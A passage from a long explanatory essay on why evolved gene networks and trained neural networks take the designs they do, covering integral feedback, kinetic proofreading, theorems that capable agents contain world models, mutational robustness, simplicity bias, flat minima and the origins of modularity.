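d*z*<sub>1</sub>/d*t* = *μ* − *ηz*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>,

d*z*<sub>2</sub>/d*t* = *θy* − *ηz*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>.

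Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the binding term and leaves d(*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)/d*t* = *μ* − *θy*, so the output returns to *μ*/*θ*. The integrator is the difference between the two amounts. Araujo and Liotta show that this is an opposer module with two integrating nodes. In 2019, Khammash's group proved a narrower result, that antithetic feedback is the only basic design that guarantees exact adaptation in any cellular network despite random fluctuations in molecule numbers.

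Araujo and Liotta's theorem applies only when the input changes and then holds steady, and the output returns exactly to its original level without fine-tuning. The modules are necessary but not sufficient, since a network that has them may never settle down. For example, negative feedback can cause oscillations.

Even with the theorem, we can't always identify the mechanism from a wiring diagram. Araujo and Liotta describe a 12-node network that can adapt in two ways with the same arrows. If node 7 is an integrator, the whole network is one opposer module. If node 6 is the integrator instead, the network also needs a balancer module downstream.

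### When nearly exact is good enough

Singhania and Tyson suggest that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in nature, and that near-perfect adaptation might serve a cell just as well. In that case, the cell doesn't need a perfect integrator. Suppose the integrator in the earlier example leaks, so that

d*z*/d*t* = *k*(*y* − 1) − *εz*,

with *ε* equal to 1% of *k*. The output then settles at about 1.04 when the input is 5 and about 1.07 when it is 8. The input has risen by 60% and the output by only 3%.

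Singhania and Tyson evolved simulated three-node circuits to find ones that adapt near-perfectly. They scored each circuit by the size of its initial response divided by the change that remained afterward, plus a small constant. In their model, nodes lose activity in proportion to how much they have and do not regulate themselves, so no node can be an exact integrator. Forty runs produced more than 500 different wirings, of which 28 had average scores above 6. All 28 contained an incoherent FFL, and some also had a negative feedback loop. Circuits that relied on negative feedback could score well, but they tended to gain an incoherent FFL when mutations could change the wiring.

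Even rough adaptation requires an incoherent FFL or a negative feedback loop. *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus* describes a theorem that a network must contain at least one of these if its output rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, after an input steps up and stays up. This restricts a network's structure much less than the theorem about exact adaptation does, because a large network is likely to have one of these somewhere, whether or not it adapts.

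### Why accuracy can require an apparently wasteful step

The task of telling similar molecules apart also limits design. A ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, has to choose the right building block from several that resemble it, and immune cells have to distinguish foreign molecules from the body's own. Both can use the fact that the right molecule stays bound longer. Suppose wrong molecules bind as often as right ones but fall off 100 times as fast. At any moment, about one wrong molecule will be bound for every 100 right ones, so the error fraction *f* is about 1/100.

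Adding binding stages does not reduce errors if every stage is at equilibrium, because the error fraction then depends only on how much more strongly the right molecule binds. In 1974, the physicist John Hopfield proposed kinetic proofreading as a solution. After a molecule binds, a reaction that uses energy and rarely runs backward moves it to a second stage, where it has another chance to fall off. The second stage removes wrong molecules about as effectively as the first, so the error fraction falls from *f* to about *f*². If *f* is 1 in 100, it falls to about 1 in 10,000.

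The improvement also costs time. Let right molecules fall off at a rate of 1 and wrong ones at a rate of 100, and let each stage pass molecules on at a rate *m*. A right molecule gets through one stage with probability *m*/(1 + *m*) and a wrong one with probability *m*/(100 + *m*). After two stages, the ratio of wrong to right molecules is

[(1 + *m*)/(100 + *m*)]².

With *m* = 1, this is about 1 in 2,550, and a quarter of the right molecules get through. With *m* = 0.1, it is about 1 in 8,300, close to *f*², but fewer than 1% of the right molecules get through.

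If the difference in binding is fixed, no equilibrium process can get the error below *f*, so greater accuracy requires energy. Someone who saw only the wiring might think that the cell was wasting this energy and throwing away good molecules. The need for energy doesn't determine which reaction provides it or how many extra stages there are.

### What capable agents must contain

Wentworth calls a result a selection theorem if it shows that any system that performs well enough on a certain test must have a certain structure. Control theorists proved an early one in the 1970s. According to Araujo and Liotta, Francis and Wonham showed that to cancel a disturbance robustly, a controller must contain a model of how the disturbance behaves over time. For a constant disturbance, this "model" is just an integrator, because an integrator's output also stays constant when there is no error. In this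 sense, the tags on a bacterium's receptors are a very simple model of its surroundings.

The good regulator theorem, a more famous result from 1970, shows much less than is claimed for it, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. It supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but by its definition, a controller that responds to every situation in the same way could count as a model.

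Richens and colleagues proved a stronger theorem about agents, meaning systems that choose actions in order to reach goals. Their environment has a finite number of states. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent can see which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. It also receives goals with up to *n* steps, and for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then work out each probability with an error of at most

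√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

The proof uses goals that work like bets. For example, the agent might have to try action *a* in state *s* 100 times. With its first move, it bets that *s*′ will follow either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. If *P* is 0.3, the best agent bets on "more than *r*" when *r* is small and switches at about *r* = 30. An observer who sees this switch can therefore estimate *P* at about 0.3.

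If *P* is 0.5 and the goals have up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and at most 0.1 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible. But the theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. They can pick the action most likely to work without knowing how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the exact probabilities from these agents' choices.

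They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Agents that gamble, forget or can't see

Three papers from 2026 relax the original assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as *δ* is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that only had to do half as well as the best could flip a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing.

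Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the true state of the environment. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. The agent needs to know the probabilities only for its first move, which is the bet. After that, it can act at random and will eventually try action *a* in state *s* as many times as it needs to. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered, and that an agent whose goals referred only to what it could observe would not need to know the underlying world.

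Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that agents do well on average and considers what they must remember. Suppose an event has an 80% chance after one history and a 20% chance after another, and the agent's latest observation is the same in both cases. If its memory is also the same, it has to bet the same way, or with the same odds, both times. It will then be right half the time on average, when it could have been right 80% of the time. An agent that is right more than half the time must therefore have different memories after the two histories.

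Such bets do not reveal exact probabilities, because an agent would bet the same way on an event with a 70% chance as on one with a 90% chance. An observer would also have to vary the odds to find the probabilities. Nayebi stresses that the structure an agent needs depends on the tests. For example, tests that come in separate blocks require what Nayebi calls informational modularity, which means that the agent's memory keeps the distinctions each block needs. It does not require separate parts of a network to handle the blocks.

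Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to find out which environment they are in. For example, if two buildings have identical junctions but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other, an agent that usually gets out of both must arrive at the junction with different memories in each. Suppose any good route reaches the junction at least 90% of the time, the agent loses 10 points for a wrong turn there, and it averages at most 0.9 points less than the best possible. Their theorem then implies that the probabilities of the agent's memory states in the two buildings differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

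However, different memories don't amount to a map of the building. To recover what each action does, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the agent's memory is good enough to estimate its chances of achieving extra goals that test the immediate effects of its actions.

### A mechanism, or only information?

The theorems about agents narrow down the mechanism less than the theorem about adaptation does. Araujo and Liotta showed that any network that adapts exactly without tuning contains integrators in a feedback loop or parallel routes that cancel. A biologist can look for these structures and try disabling them. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows only that someone could calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices.

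An astronomer could work out a place's latitude from a table of its sunrise and sunset times, even though the latitude isn't written in the table. Likewise, a capable agent's network must contain information about the environment, because the network produces the agent's choices, but that information need not be in one place or in a form that resembles a map. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses a model to plan. In Cifuentes's proof, the best agent does no planning after its first move.

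The adaptation theorem would be more useful for predicting mechanisms, but a trained neural network may not meet its conditions. Cells need circuits that tolerate variation in protein levels, whereas every copy of a trained network has the same weights. A network could therefore adapt by having two effects cancel exactly, which is too fragile a solution for a cell. If training only rewards keeping the average error small, a leaky integrator may also be good enough. We would need evidence that the network had to keep returning to the same level even when its weights changed before expecting anything closer to the bacterial design.

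## Does the search itself favor robust and simple designs?

Most tasks have several workable designs, but evolution or training may reach some far more often than others. One possible reason is that more genotypes produce those designs. A genotype is a full set of heritable instructions, such as a DNA sequence or a list of regulatory links. Another possible reason is that those designs usually still work after a mutation, so a lineage that has one rarely loses it. Biologists call this mutational robustness. Some robustness comes from the task, as with integral feedback in bacterial adaptation, but a search can also produce robustness that the task doesn't require.

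### Why large populations become robust

A neutral network consists of all the genotypes that perform a function equally well, with a line joining any two that differ by a single mutation. All its members leave the same number of offspring, so we might expect a population to spread evenly over them.

A large population does not, for reasons that van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen worked out in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*. Suppose that mutants outside the neutral network die. A genotype with many neighbors on the network loses fewer of its mutant offspring, and it also gains more mutants from those neighbors. In the long run, the share *P*<sub>s</sub> of the population at genotype *s* satisfies

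*d* × *P*<sub>s</sub> = Σ *P*<sub>t</sub>,

where the sum runs over the neighbors of *s* on the network, and *d* is the average number of such neighbors per individual. Only the shape of the network matters here, since the equation does not contain the mutation rate.

For example, suppose a central genotype has four neighbors, each connected only to it. The equation then gives *d* = 2, with a third of the population at the center and a sixth at each of the other genotypes. If the population were spread evenly, with a fifth at each genotype, the average would be 1.6.

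The effect requires a population large enough to occupy many genotypes at once. If the population size times the mutation rate is far below 1, nearly every individual has the same genotype, and the population moves only when a neutral mutant spreads to all of it by chance. Over time, the population spends the same amount of time at each genotype and gains no extra robustness.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules with 18 bases. The 51,028 sequences in one neutral network all folded into the same shape. Each sequence has 54 single mutants, and on average 12.0 of these stayed on the network. The theory predicted that a large population would raise this average to 15.7, and the simulated populations reached that value whether they started from robust or fragile sequences.

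In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007), Bloom, Lu and colleagues mutated the gene for an enzyme, cytochrome P450, in the laboratory and kept variants with at least 75% of the starting enzyme's activity. In one experiment, they tested 435 mutants per generation and let all the successful ones reproduce. In 22 others, the population was a single sequence, and only a mutant that passed the same test could replace it. At the end, 50 ± 2% of new mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39 ± 2% from the single-sequence populations.

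The enzymes from the large population were also more stable, which helps explain why they tolerated more mutations. Bloom and colleagues ran the large population only once, but the size of the difference fits the theory. They estimate that many viruses and some bacteria have large enough populations for the effect to matter, while humans and other multicellular organisms probably do not.

### Gene networks that differ 300-fold in robustness

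Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007) applied the idea to gene regulation in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*. Each point on their neutral network is a whole gene network, and neighboring points differ in one regulatory link. In the simplest version of their model, every gene is on or off, and its next state depends on whether the other genes activate or repress it more strongly. A gene network is viable if it goes from a given starting pattern of activity to a given final pattern and stays there.

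Viable networks are extremely rare, making up only about five in a billion random networks with 20 genes and 200 links. For five genes and six or seven links, Ciliberti and colleagues found 37,338 viable networks among about 63 million. A random walk that changed one link at a time reached all of them without passing through a nonviable network, so evolution could move between them through single-link changes.

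The viable networks differed greatly in robustness. In a sample of networks with 20 genes, the share of single-link changes that a network survived ranged from 0.3% to 98%. Selection for viability alone made large populations more robust than the average viable network, by a factor of about three when the networks had 40 genes. As with RNA, the effect requires a population large enough, or a mutation rate high enough, that the product of population size, number of genes and mutation rate is far above 1.

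*Evolution of gene regulatory networks* (Papadadonakis, Kioukis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much the wiring can change while performance stays nearly the same. In a simulated population of 100 individuals with ten genes each, 14 different networks each spread to at least half of the population while average fitness hardly changed.

These simulations leave out a large class of networks. In *Most Networks in Wagner's Model Are Cycling*, Pinho, Borenstein and Feldman (2012) found that random networks in this family of models more often repeat a cycle than settle into one pattern, and that earlier evolutionary studies usually did not let cycling networks survive. Ciliberti and colleagues also treated function as all or nothing, whereas real cells can do a job with varying degrees of success.

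### Separating function from search

An evolved network may have a feature because networks that work well usually have it, or because the evolutionary search favored it. Comparing evolved networks with random ones can't separate these explanations, since most random networks don't work. It is better to compare them with networks chosen at random from those that perform equally well. If the feature is equally common in both groups, it is typical of networks that perform that well, but if it is more common in the evolved group, the search must have contributed.

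Networks that perform well are hard to find by chance. Nagata and Kikuchi (2020), in *Emergence of cooperative bistability and robustness of gene regulatory networks*, studied model networks with up to 32 genes, including one input gene and one output gene. They defined fitness, from 0 to 1, as the difference in the output's steady level when the input was on and when it was off. With 32 genes and 80 links, only about three random networks in 10<sup>19</sup> scored 0.99 or more. Their program therefore moved one link at a time and chose which moves to accept so that it visited rare, high-scoring networks as often as common, low-scoring ones. It only sampled networks and did not simulate a population or inheritance.

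The program found 4,528 networks that scored at least 0.99. Coherent FFLs were the most common three-gene loops in these networks. They were much more common than in networks that scored near zero, while incoherent FFLs were rarer. The task involved only steady levels, so a delay brought no benefit, and the program did not duplicate genes, so duplication can't explain the loops either. A more likely reason is that a coherent loop's two paths change the output in the same direction and so produce a larger response. But one kind of incoherent FFL is also common in *E. coli*, so a need for large steady responses can't by itself explain the loops found in real cells.

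Kaneko and Kikuchi (2022) added the comparison with evolution in *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype*. They used a similar task but also allowed genes to regulate themselves and each other. In each generation, the best 500 of 1,000 networks survived, and each left one copy with one link moved at random. The table compares the evolved networks with sampled networks of about the same fitness. A link is essential if deleting it lowers fitness below 0.8.

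| Networks with fitness of 0.99 or more | Sampled | Evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Most common number of essential links, out of 80 | 15 | 3 |
| Share with no essential links | 0.4% | Over 2% |
| Share with only one path from input to output | 4% | 0.1% |
| Numbers of FFLs and other common motifs | Almost the same | Almost the same |

The mutation procedure explains why evolution reduced the number of essential links. Each copy loses one of its 80 links before gaining a new one. If 15 links are essential, the deletion disables about 19% of copies, compared with 4% if only three are essential. The more robust network therefore leaves more working descendants, even though it performs no better itself.

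Kaneko and Kikuchi also ran longer simulations in which scores above 0.99 brought no further advantage. When all the surviving networks first reached 0.99, the number of essential links still varied widely among them. As evolution continued, the most common number fell to two in some runs and four in others, so the networks kept becoming more robust after their performance had stopped improving.

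In this model, the search added robustness but hardly affected the motifs. If the same were true of other tasks, we would learn more from motifs about what a network does than about how it arose. But in Xiong, Gerstein and Masel's simulations of pulse-making circuits, two motifs worked equally well, and the one that was easier to reach generally evolved more often.

### What noise adds

Real cells with the same genes differ because molecules are few and conditions vary. In *How Is Gene-Regulatory Evolution Affected by Cell-to-Cell Variability?*, Estrella Dzib and Holehouse (2026) studied how this variation affects evolving networks. In their simulations, every gene regulates every other gene, and selection favors reaching a particular pattern of activity. Each time a network runs, a random factor multiplies the strength of each link. Most links get weaker, but a few get much stronger.

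Before evolution, 50.4% of the FFLs were coherent. Evolution without noise raised the share only to 51.9%, while evolution with strong noise raised it to 71.6%. To see why noise has this effect, let *P* be +1 for a gene that should be on and −1 for one that should be off. A link between two genes helps to maintain the pattern if its sign equals the product of their *P* values. If all the links in an FFL help, the indirect path from A to C has the sign

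(*P*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>) × (*P*<sub>B</sub>*P*<sub>C</sub>) = *P*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>C</sub>,

because *P*<sub>B</sub> times itself is 1. This is also the sign of the direct path, so the loop is coherent. Without noise, a few unhelpful links do little harm as long as the others outweigh them. With noise, one of them may suddenly become strong enough to switch a gene to the wrong state.

Networks evolved without noise were already more robust to mutation than unevolved ones, and noise made their usual activity patterns even more robust. Selection at least partly explains this extra robustness, because a network that tolerates noise performs better in its own lifetime. Ciliberti and colleagues had also found that noise-tolerant networks tend to tolerate mutations.

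However, the study does not explain why *E. coli* has more feed-forward loops than shuffled networks do. When every gene regulates every other gene, the number of these loops is fixed, and only the share that is coherent can change.

### Why simple outputs are common

The number of genotypes that produce an output also affects how often evolution finds it. Suppose a monkey types at random. To produce "01" repeated 500 times, it would have to hit 1,000 correct keys in a row. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, a 21-character command can produce the same text. Random programs therefore produce repetitive outputs much more often than random typing does.

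The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can calculate this length exactly, so researchers estimate it, for example by how much a compression program can shrink the output. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derive an upper limit on the probability that a random input, such as a random genotype, gives output *x*:

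*P*(*x*) ≤ 2<sup>−*aK*(*x*) − *b*</sup>,

where *K*(*x*) is the estimated complexity and *a* and *b* are constants for the system in question. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, an output of complexity 10 has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, and one of complexity 20 has at most about one in a million. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) looked for a bias toward simplicity in evolution. In one simulation, a genome specified square tiles and which of their sides stuck together. Selection favored shapes made of 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit. The 17 most symmetric shapes made up about a millionth of the total, but about 30% of the shapes that took over were among them. A symmetric shape can use the same kind of join several times, so it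 needs fewer instructions, and more genomes produce it. These shapes therefore appeared much more often, and selection can act only on variants that appear.

Natural molecules show a similar pattern. RNA molecules 30 bases long can fold into about three million shapes, of which a database of natural RNA contains 17,603. Shapes that appear more often among random sequences also tend to appear more often in the database, with a correlation of 0.71.

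Johnston and colleagues also studied a model with 60 equations and 156 parameters of the gene network that controls cell division in yeast. They varied the parameters at random five million times and recorded when the level of one protein complex rose and fell. Simple patterns of rise and fall were by far the most common, and the pattern in normal yeast was the simplest and most likely.

This is weaker evidence than the tile simulation, in which all the shapes were equally fit. A simple rise and fall might be what a dividing cell needs, so selection could have favored it too. The random values also ranged only from 0.25 to 2 times the normal value, which may have made the normal curve more likely.

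The formula gives only an upper limit on an output's probability, so it rules out common complex outputs but allows rare simple ones. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that many simple outputs are improbable. Not every system has the bias. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* describes an artificial system, defined by a matrix, in which random genotypes do not favor simple outputs.

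When simple outputs have more genotypes, they are usually also more robust, because a mutation is more likely to lead to another genotype with the same output. The two reasons for a design to be common therefore often occur together.

### Flat minima

In a neural network, the weights correspond to the genotype, and the function that the network computes corresponds to the output. Instead of counting genotypes, we can measure the volume of weight space that gives a particular function. The counterpart of mutational robustness is flatness. Training tends to end near a minimum of the loss, where no small change in the weights makes the loss lower. The minimum is flat if small changes hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Near a minimum, changing one weight by *δ* raises the loss by about

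½*hδ*²,

where *h* is the curvature. A change of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss if *h* is 2, but adds 1 if *h* is 200.

*Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) traces the interest in flat minima to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who argued that networks at flat minima should generalize better to examples not seen in training. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains part of the reasoning, which is that weights at a flat minimum need less precision, so the network has a shorter description. For instance, specifying a weight between 0 and 1 takes about three bits if it can be off by up to a tenth, but about ten bits if it can be off by only a thousandth.

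*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) divides the usual explanation of why trained networks generalize into two hypotheses, that flat minima generalize better and that gradient descent tends to find minima with large volumes, which are flat. If one minimum lets each of 100 weights vary over twice the range that another does, its volume is 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, times as large.

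A basic objection is that flatness can change while the function stays the same. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *w*<sub>1</sub>, passes the result on if it is positive, and then multiplies it by *w*<sub>2</sub>. A network with weights of 1 and 1 gives the same output for every input as one with weights of 10 and 0.1. But adding 0.1 to *w*<sub>2</sub> raises any positive output by 10% in the first network and doubles it in the second. Many measures of flatness would therefore give the two networks different values even though both generalize equally well.

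The experimental evidence is mixed too. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) cites work that found a strong correlation between flatness and generalization in most cases, but notes that the mathematical guarantees cover only a few kinds of network. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that standard methods for improving generalization often led to sharper minima, sometimes along with better performance. It also showed that a network with a tighter boundary between two classes can be sharper even when it generalizes perfectly. The reason may be that a function that changes abruptly is more sensitive to its weights.

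So flatness alone doesn't explain generalization. It may still help explain it when we compare networks of the same kind on the same task, much as Kaneko and Kikuchi compared robustness only between gene networks of equal fitness.

### Where the preference for simple functions comes from

Trained networks might favor simple functions because gradient descent steers toward them or because most weight settings produce them anyway. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their networks received seven bits and gave a yes-or-no answer, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times, without training, and recorded which function each network computed.

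A given simple function was much more common than a given complex one, by a margin that depended on the spread of the random weights. The number of functions of complexity *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>. If the probability of each one falls as 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is close to what happened when the weights had a standard deviation of 1. If the probability falls only as 2<sup>−*K*/2</sup>, functions of complexity 40 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20. With a standard deviation of 8, the bias was also too weak to offset the larger number of complex functions.

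Mingard and colleagues then trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2<sup>64</sup> functions fit the training examples perfectly, and picking one of these at random would do no better than guessing on the other inputs. Both kinds of network reached zero training error, but when the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the test inputs. Gradient descent did not compensate for the weaker bias. Both kinds did poorly when the correct function was very complex.

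This is good evidence that much of the preference is present before training. Mingard and colleagues could also predict how often training would find different functions by combining the probabilities from random weights with how well the functions fit the data. They attribute the preference to the network's architecture, but in this experiment they varied the spread of the weights, which also changed where training started. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the preference comes from the architecture alone.

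The optimizer can still matter. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* cites studies of whether stochastic gradient descent and two features of network design reduce sharpness. Mingard and colleagues set out to explain why large networks generalize at all, which they distinguish from how to make a network that already generalizes do better. The choice of optimizer may matter more for improving a network that already generalizes.

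Kaneko and Kikuchi suggested also using their comparison of evolved and sampled networks to study machine learning. Mingard and colleagues provide part of such a comparison, between the functions that training finds and those that random weights produce. But evolution changed the robustness of gene networks while leaving their performance the same. Training could likewise change how a neural network computes a function without changing which function it computes, and a comparison of functions would not show this.

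### Simple functions, tangled circuits

Simplicity bias concerns what a system does, and a simple function can have a complicated implementation. The yeast model produced both simple and complex curves from the same 60 equations. Nearly all of Nagata and Kikuchi's best networks had two stable states at some levels of the input. In a real cell, two genes that repress each other can produce this behavior, but their model did not allow that arrangement, and its networks relied on many genes acting together.

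Farheen, Boroda and colleagues (2026) describe an even clearer case in *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?*. Their networks consist of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. With two external inputs and one output, a network can compute only 16 functions, however many gates it has. The number of possible wirings grows roughly as *N*<sup>*N*</sup> for *N* gates, which is about 10<sup>200</sup> for 100 gates. Two gates are enough to compute AND, but a network of 1,000 gates can also compute it, with most of its links having no effect on the output. In the larger networks, almost all of the mutations that failed to spread were neutral, so there was little selection against these extra links.

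The experiments with random weights show the same thing about neural networks. Many of those networks computed simple functions before any training, so the simplicity of a network's function is not, by itself, a reason to expect tidy modules or recognizable circuits inside it.

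## Why are living networks modular?

The networks in living cells tend to divide into modules, which needs explaining because a network can do a simple job with tangled wiring. Simulated evolution usually doesn't produce modules. Thompson's chip had none, and in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) note that attempts to evolve modular neural networks had failed unless researchers used special goals, mutations strongly biased toward modules or learning during a network's lifetime. Biologists have proposed several explanations for the difference, and comparing them requires a way to measure modularity.

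### Putting a number on modularity

The standard score, *Q*, starts from a proposed division of the network into modules. It is the share of links that fall inside modules minus the share that we would expect there by chance:

*Q* = Σ [*l*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)²].

The sum runs over the modules. *L* is the number of links in the whole network, *l* is the number inside one module, and *d* is the total number of link ends at that module's nodes.

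Take two triangles joined by a single link, which makes six nodes and seven links. Each triangle has three links inside it, and its nodes have 2, 2 and 3 links, so *d* is 7. With the triangles as modules,

*Q* = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36.

*Q* falls to 0.12 if we move one of the two connecting nodes into the other triangle's module, and to 0 if we put all six nodes in one module. In practice, a computer searches for the division with the highest *Q*, and that value is the network's score.

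Because the search picks the best division, even random networks score above zero, especially if they have few links. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, Espinosa-Soto (2018) generated random networks of ten nodes, which scored 0.28 on average with 20 links and 0.14 with 50. Researchers therefore often compare a network with shuffled versions of itself, as they do for motifs. Small networks rarely stand out in this comparison. The six nodes in the example can be connected in 54 ways without changing how many links each one has. Six of those ways again produce two triangles joined by a link, so one shuffled network in nine would score as high as the original.

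Espinosa-Soto made this comparison for 12 gene networks that guide development in plants and animals. All 12 were more modular than the average of their shuffled versions. If each network were equally likely to fall above or below that average, all 12 would fall above it about once in 4,000 times. The network for early sea urchin development, with 79 nodes, scored 0.53, against 0.36 ± 0.015 for its shuffled versions. The network for the development of B cells, a kind of immune cell, scored about the same as its shuffled versions, at 0.38 against 0.37 ± 0.04. These networks come from models of processes that biologists already understood fairly well, so they may not be typical.

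*Q* also measures only the wiring, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the modules do separate jobs. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* suggests that the connections between two parts of a neural network may have to be extremely sparse before the parts specialize.

### Goals that change in parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve because organisms keep facing the same subtasks in new combinations. They called these changing demands modularly varying goals and tested the idea with genetic algorithms.

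One experiment evolved circuits of logic gates and switched the goal every 20 generations. For a circuit with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, one goal could be to detect when X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W, and the next when X differs from Y *or* Z differs from W. Each switch changes the right answer for 8 of the 16 possible input combinations. But if the circuit has one module that compares X with Y and another that compares Z with W, only the part that combines their outputs has to change.

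The other experiment evolved small neural networks that read a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Certain patterns in the left and right halves counted as objects. The goal alternated between detecting whether both halves contained an object and detecting whether at least one did.

Kashtan and Alon reported that evolution produced tangled networks when the goal stayed fixed, but networks with recurring motifs and a separate module for each subtask when the goal alternated. Evolution also found good solutions faster with alternating goals. According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), goals that changed at random did not produce modules and sped up evolution less. Later work by the same group suggested that a change of goal can help by freeing a population stuck on a local peak, where every small mutation lowers fitness. Modularity fell once the goal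 stopped changing.

A small calculation shows how switching between goals could favor separate parts. Suppose a circuit's output is *ax* + *by*, where *x* and *y* are inputs and *a* and *b* are the strengths of two links. If the first goal is an output of 1 when both inputs are 1, then *a* + *b* must be 1, and strengths of 0.5 and 0.5 work as well as 1 and 0. If the second goal is an output of 1 when *x* is 1 and *y* is −1, then *a* − *b* must be 1. Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 meets both goals, so a population that has to keep switching between them does best without the link from *y*.

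The calculation works because goals switch soon and often. If they change rarely, a modular network has no advantage most of the time, since its benefit lies in future adaptation. That benefit can also be more complicated than faster adaptation. Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026), in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, modeled organisms with two traits. When every mutation affected both traits, the one under stronger selection improved exponentially faster. When each mutation affected only one, the two traits eventually improved at the same rate.

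### An attempt that did not reproduce the result

In 2022, a team at AI Safety Camp, a program for people starting out in AI safety research, tried to repeat the retina experiment. Its networks did not become modular, whether the goal was fixed or alternating. The team got the same result with different mutation rates, population sizes and ways of selecting parents.

In its replication, the team used a simpler rule for choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon had, and it left out the logic circuits because the neural networks were easier to program. The team argued that an effect general enough to explain modularity throughout biology should not depend on such details.

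The team proposed that switching repeatedly between the same two goals might favor networks that are fine-tuned for that one switch. A tangled network could need only one or two mutations to turn "and" into "or," in which case selection would not replace it with a modular one. To prevent this, the team suggested drawing each new goal from a large set that shares the same subtasks, so that no goal is repeated. It also considered another explanation, that its program could not find the modular solutions.

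Clune and colleagues had already found independent evidence for the original result. They evolved networks on nearly the same retina task, with mutations modeled closely on Kashtan and Alon's. Alternating goals raised modularity, but the effect was weak when the goals changed too slowly. The original finding was therefore probably not a fluke, though it seems to depend on the setup. Kashtan still had the original code in 2022 and was willing to share it, which would allow a much better test of both experiments.

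### Bacteria in changing habitats

If changing goals produce modules in nature, organisms in more variable habitats should have more modular networks. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) tested this in 117 species of bacteria. In a metabolic network, the nodes are chemicals in the cell and the links are reactions that turn one into another. Parter and colleagues ranked the species' habitats in six classes of variability, from the inside of a host, where conditions hardly change, to soil. Modularity rose with variability, with a correlation of 0.63. Species in more variable habitats also had larger networks, and allowing for size reduced the correlation to 0.24, which was still statistically significant.

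Modularity may help organisms whose surroundings vary, as two bacteria illustrate. *E. coli* has separate pathways for making the amino acid histidine and for making purines, which are components of DNA. Both pathways produce a chemical called AICAR. *E. coli* may find either histidine or purines in its surroundings, so it benefits from being able to run one pathway without the other. Its relative *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and always has to make histidine for them. *Buchnera* has partly merged the two pathways and uses the AICAR from histidine production to make purines.

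The broader correlation has not held up well. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the species. The correlation was 0.31 with an early version of the reaction database, but −0.03 with an updated version. The updates had increased the number of links in the typical network by about 60%. Bacteria in the most constant habitats tended to gain whole new pathways, while those in variable habitats gained more links between chemicals already in the network, which blurred the existing modules. The original pattern was therefore probably a measurement artifact, although Takemoto allows that a better measure of habitat variability might still reveal an effect.

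Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* points out that species with modular networks may adapt more easily and so spread into more kinds of habitat.

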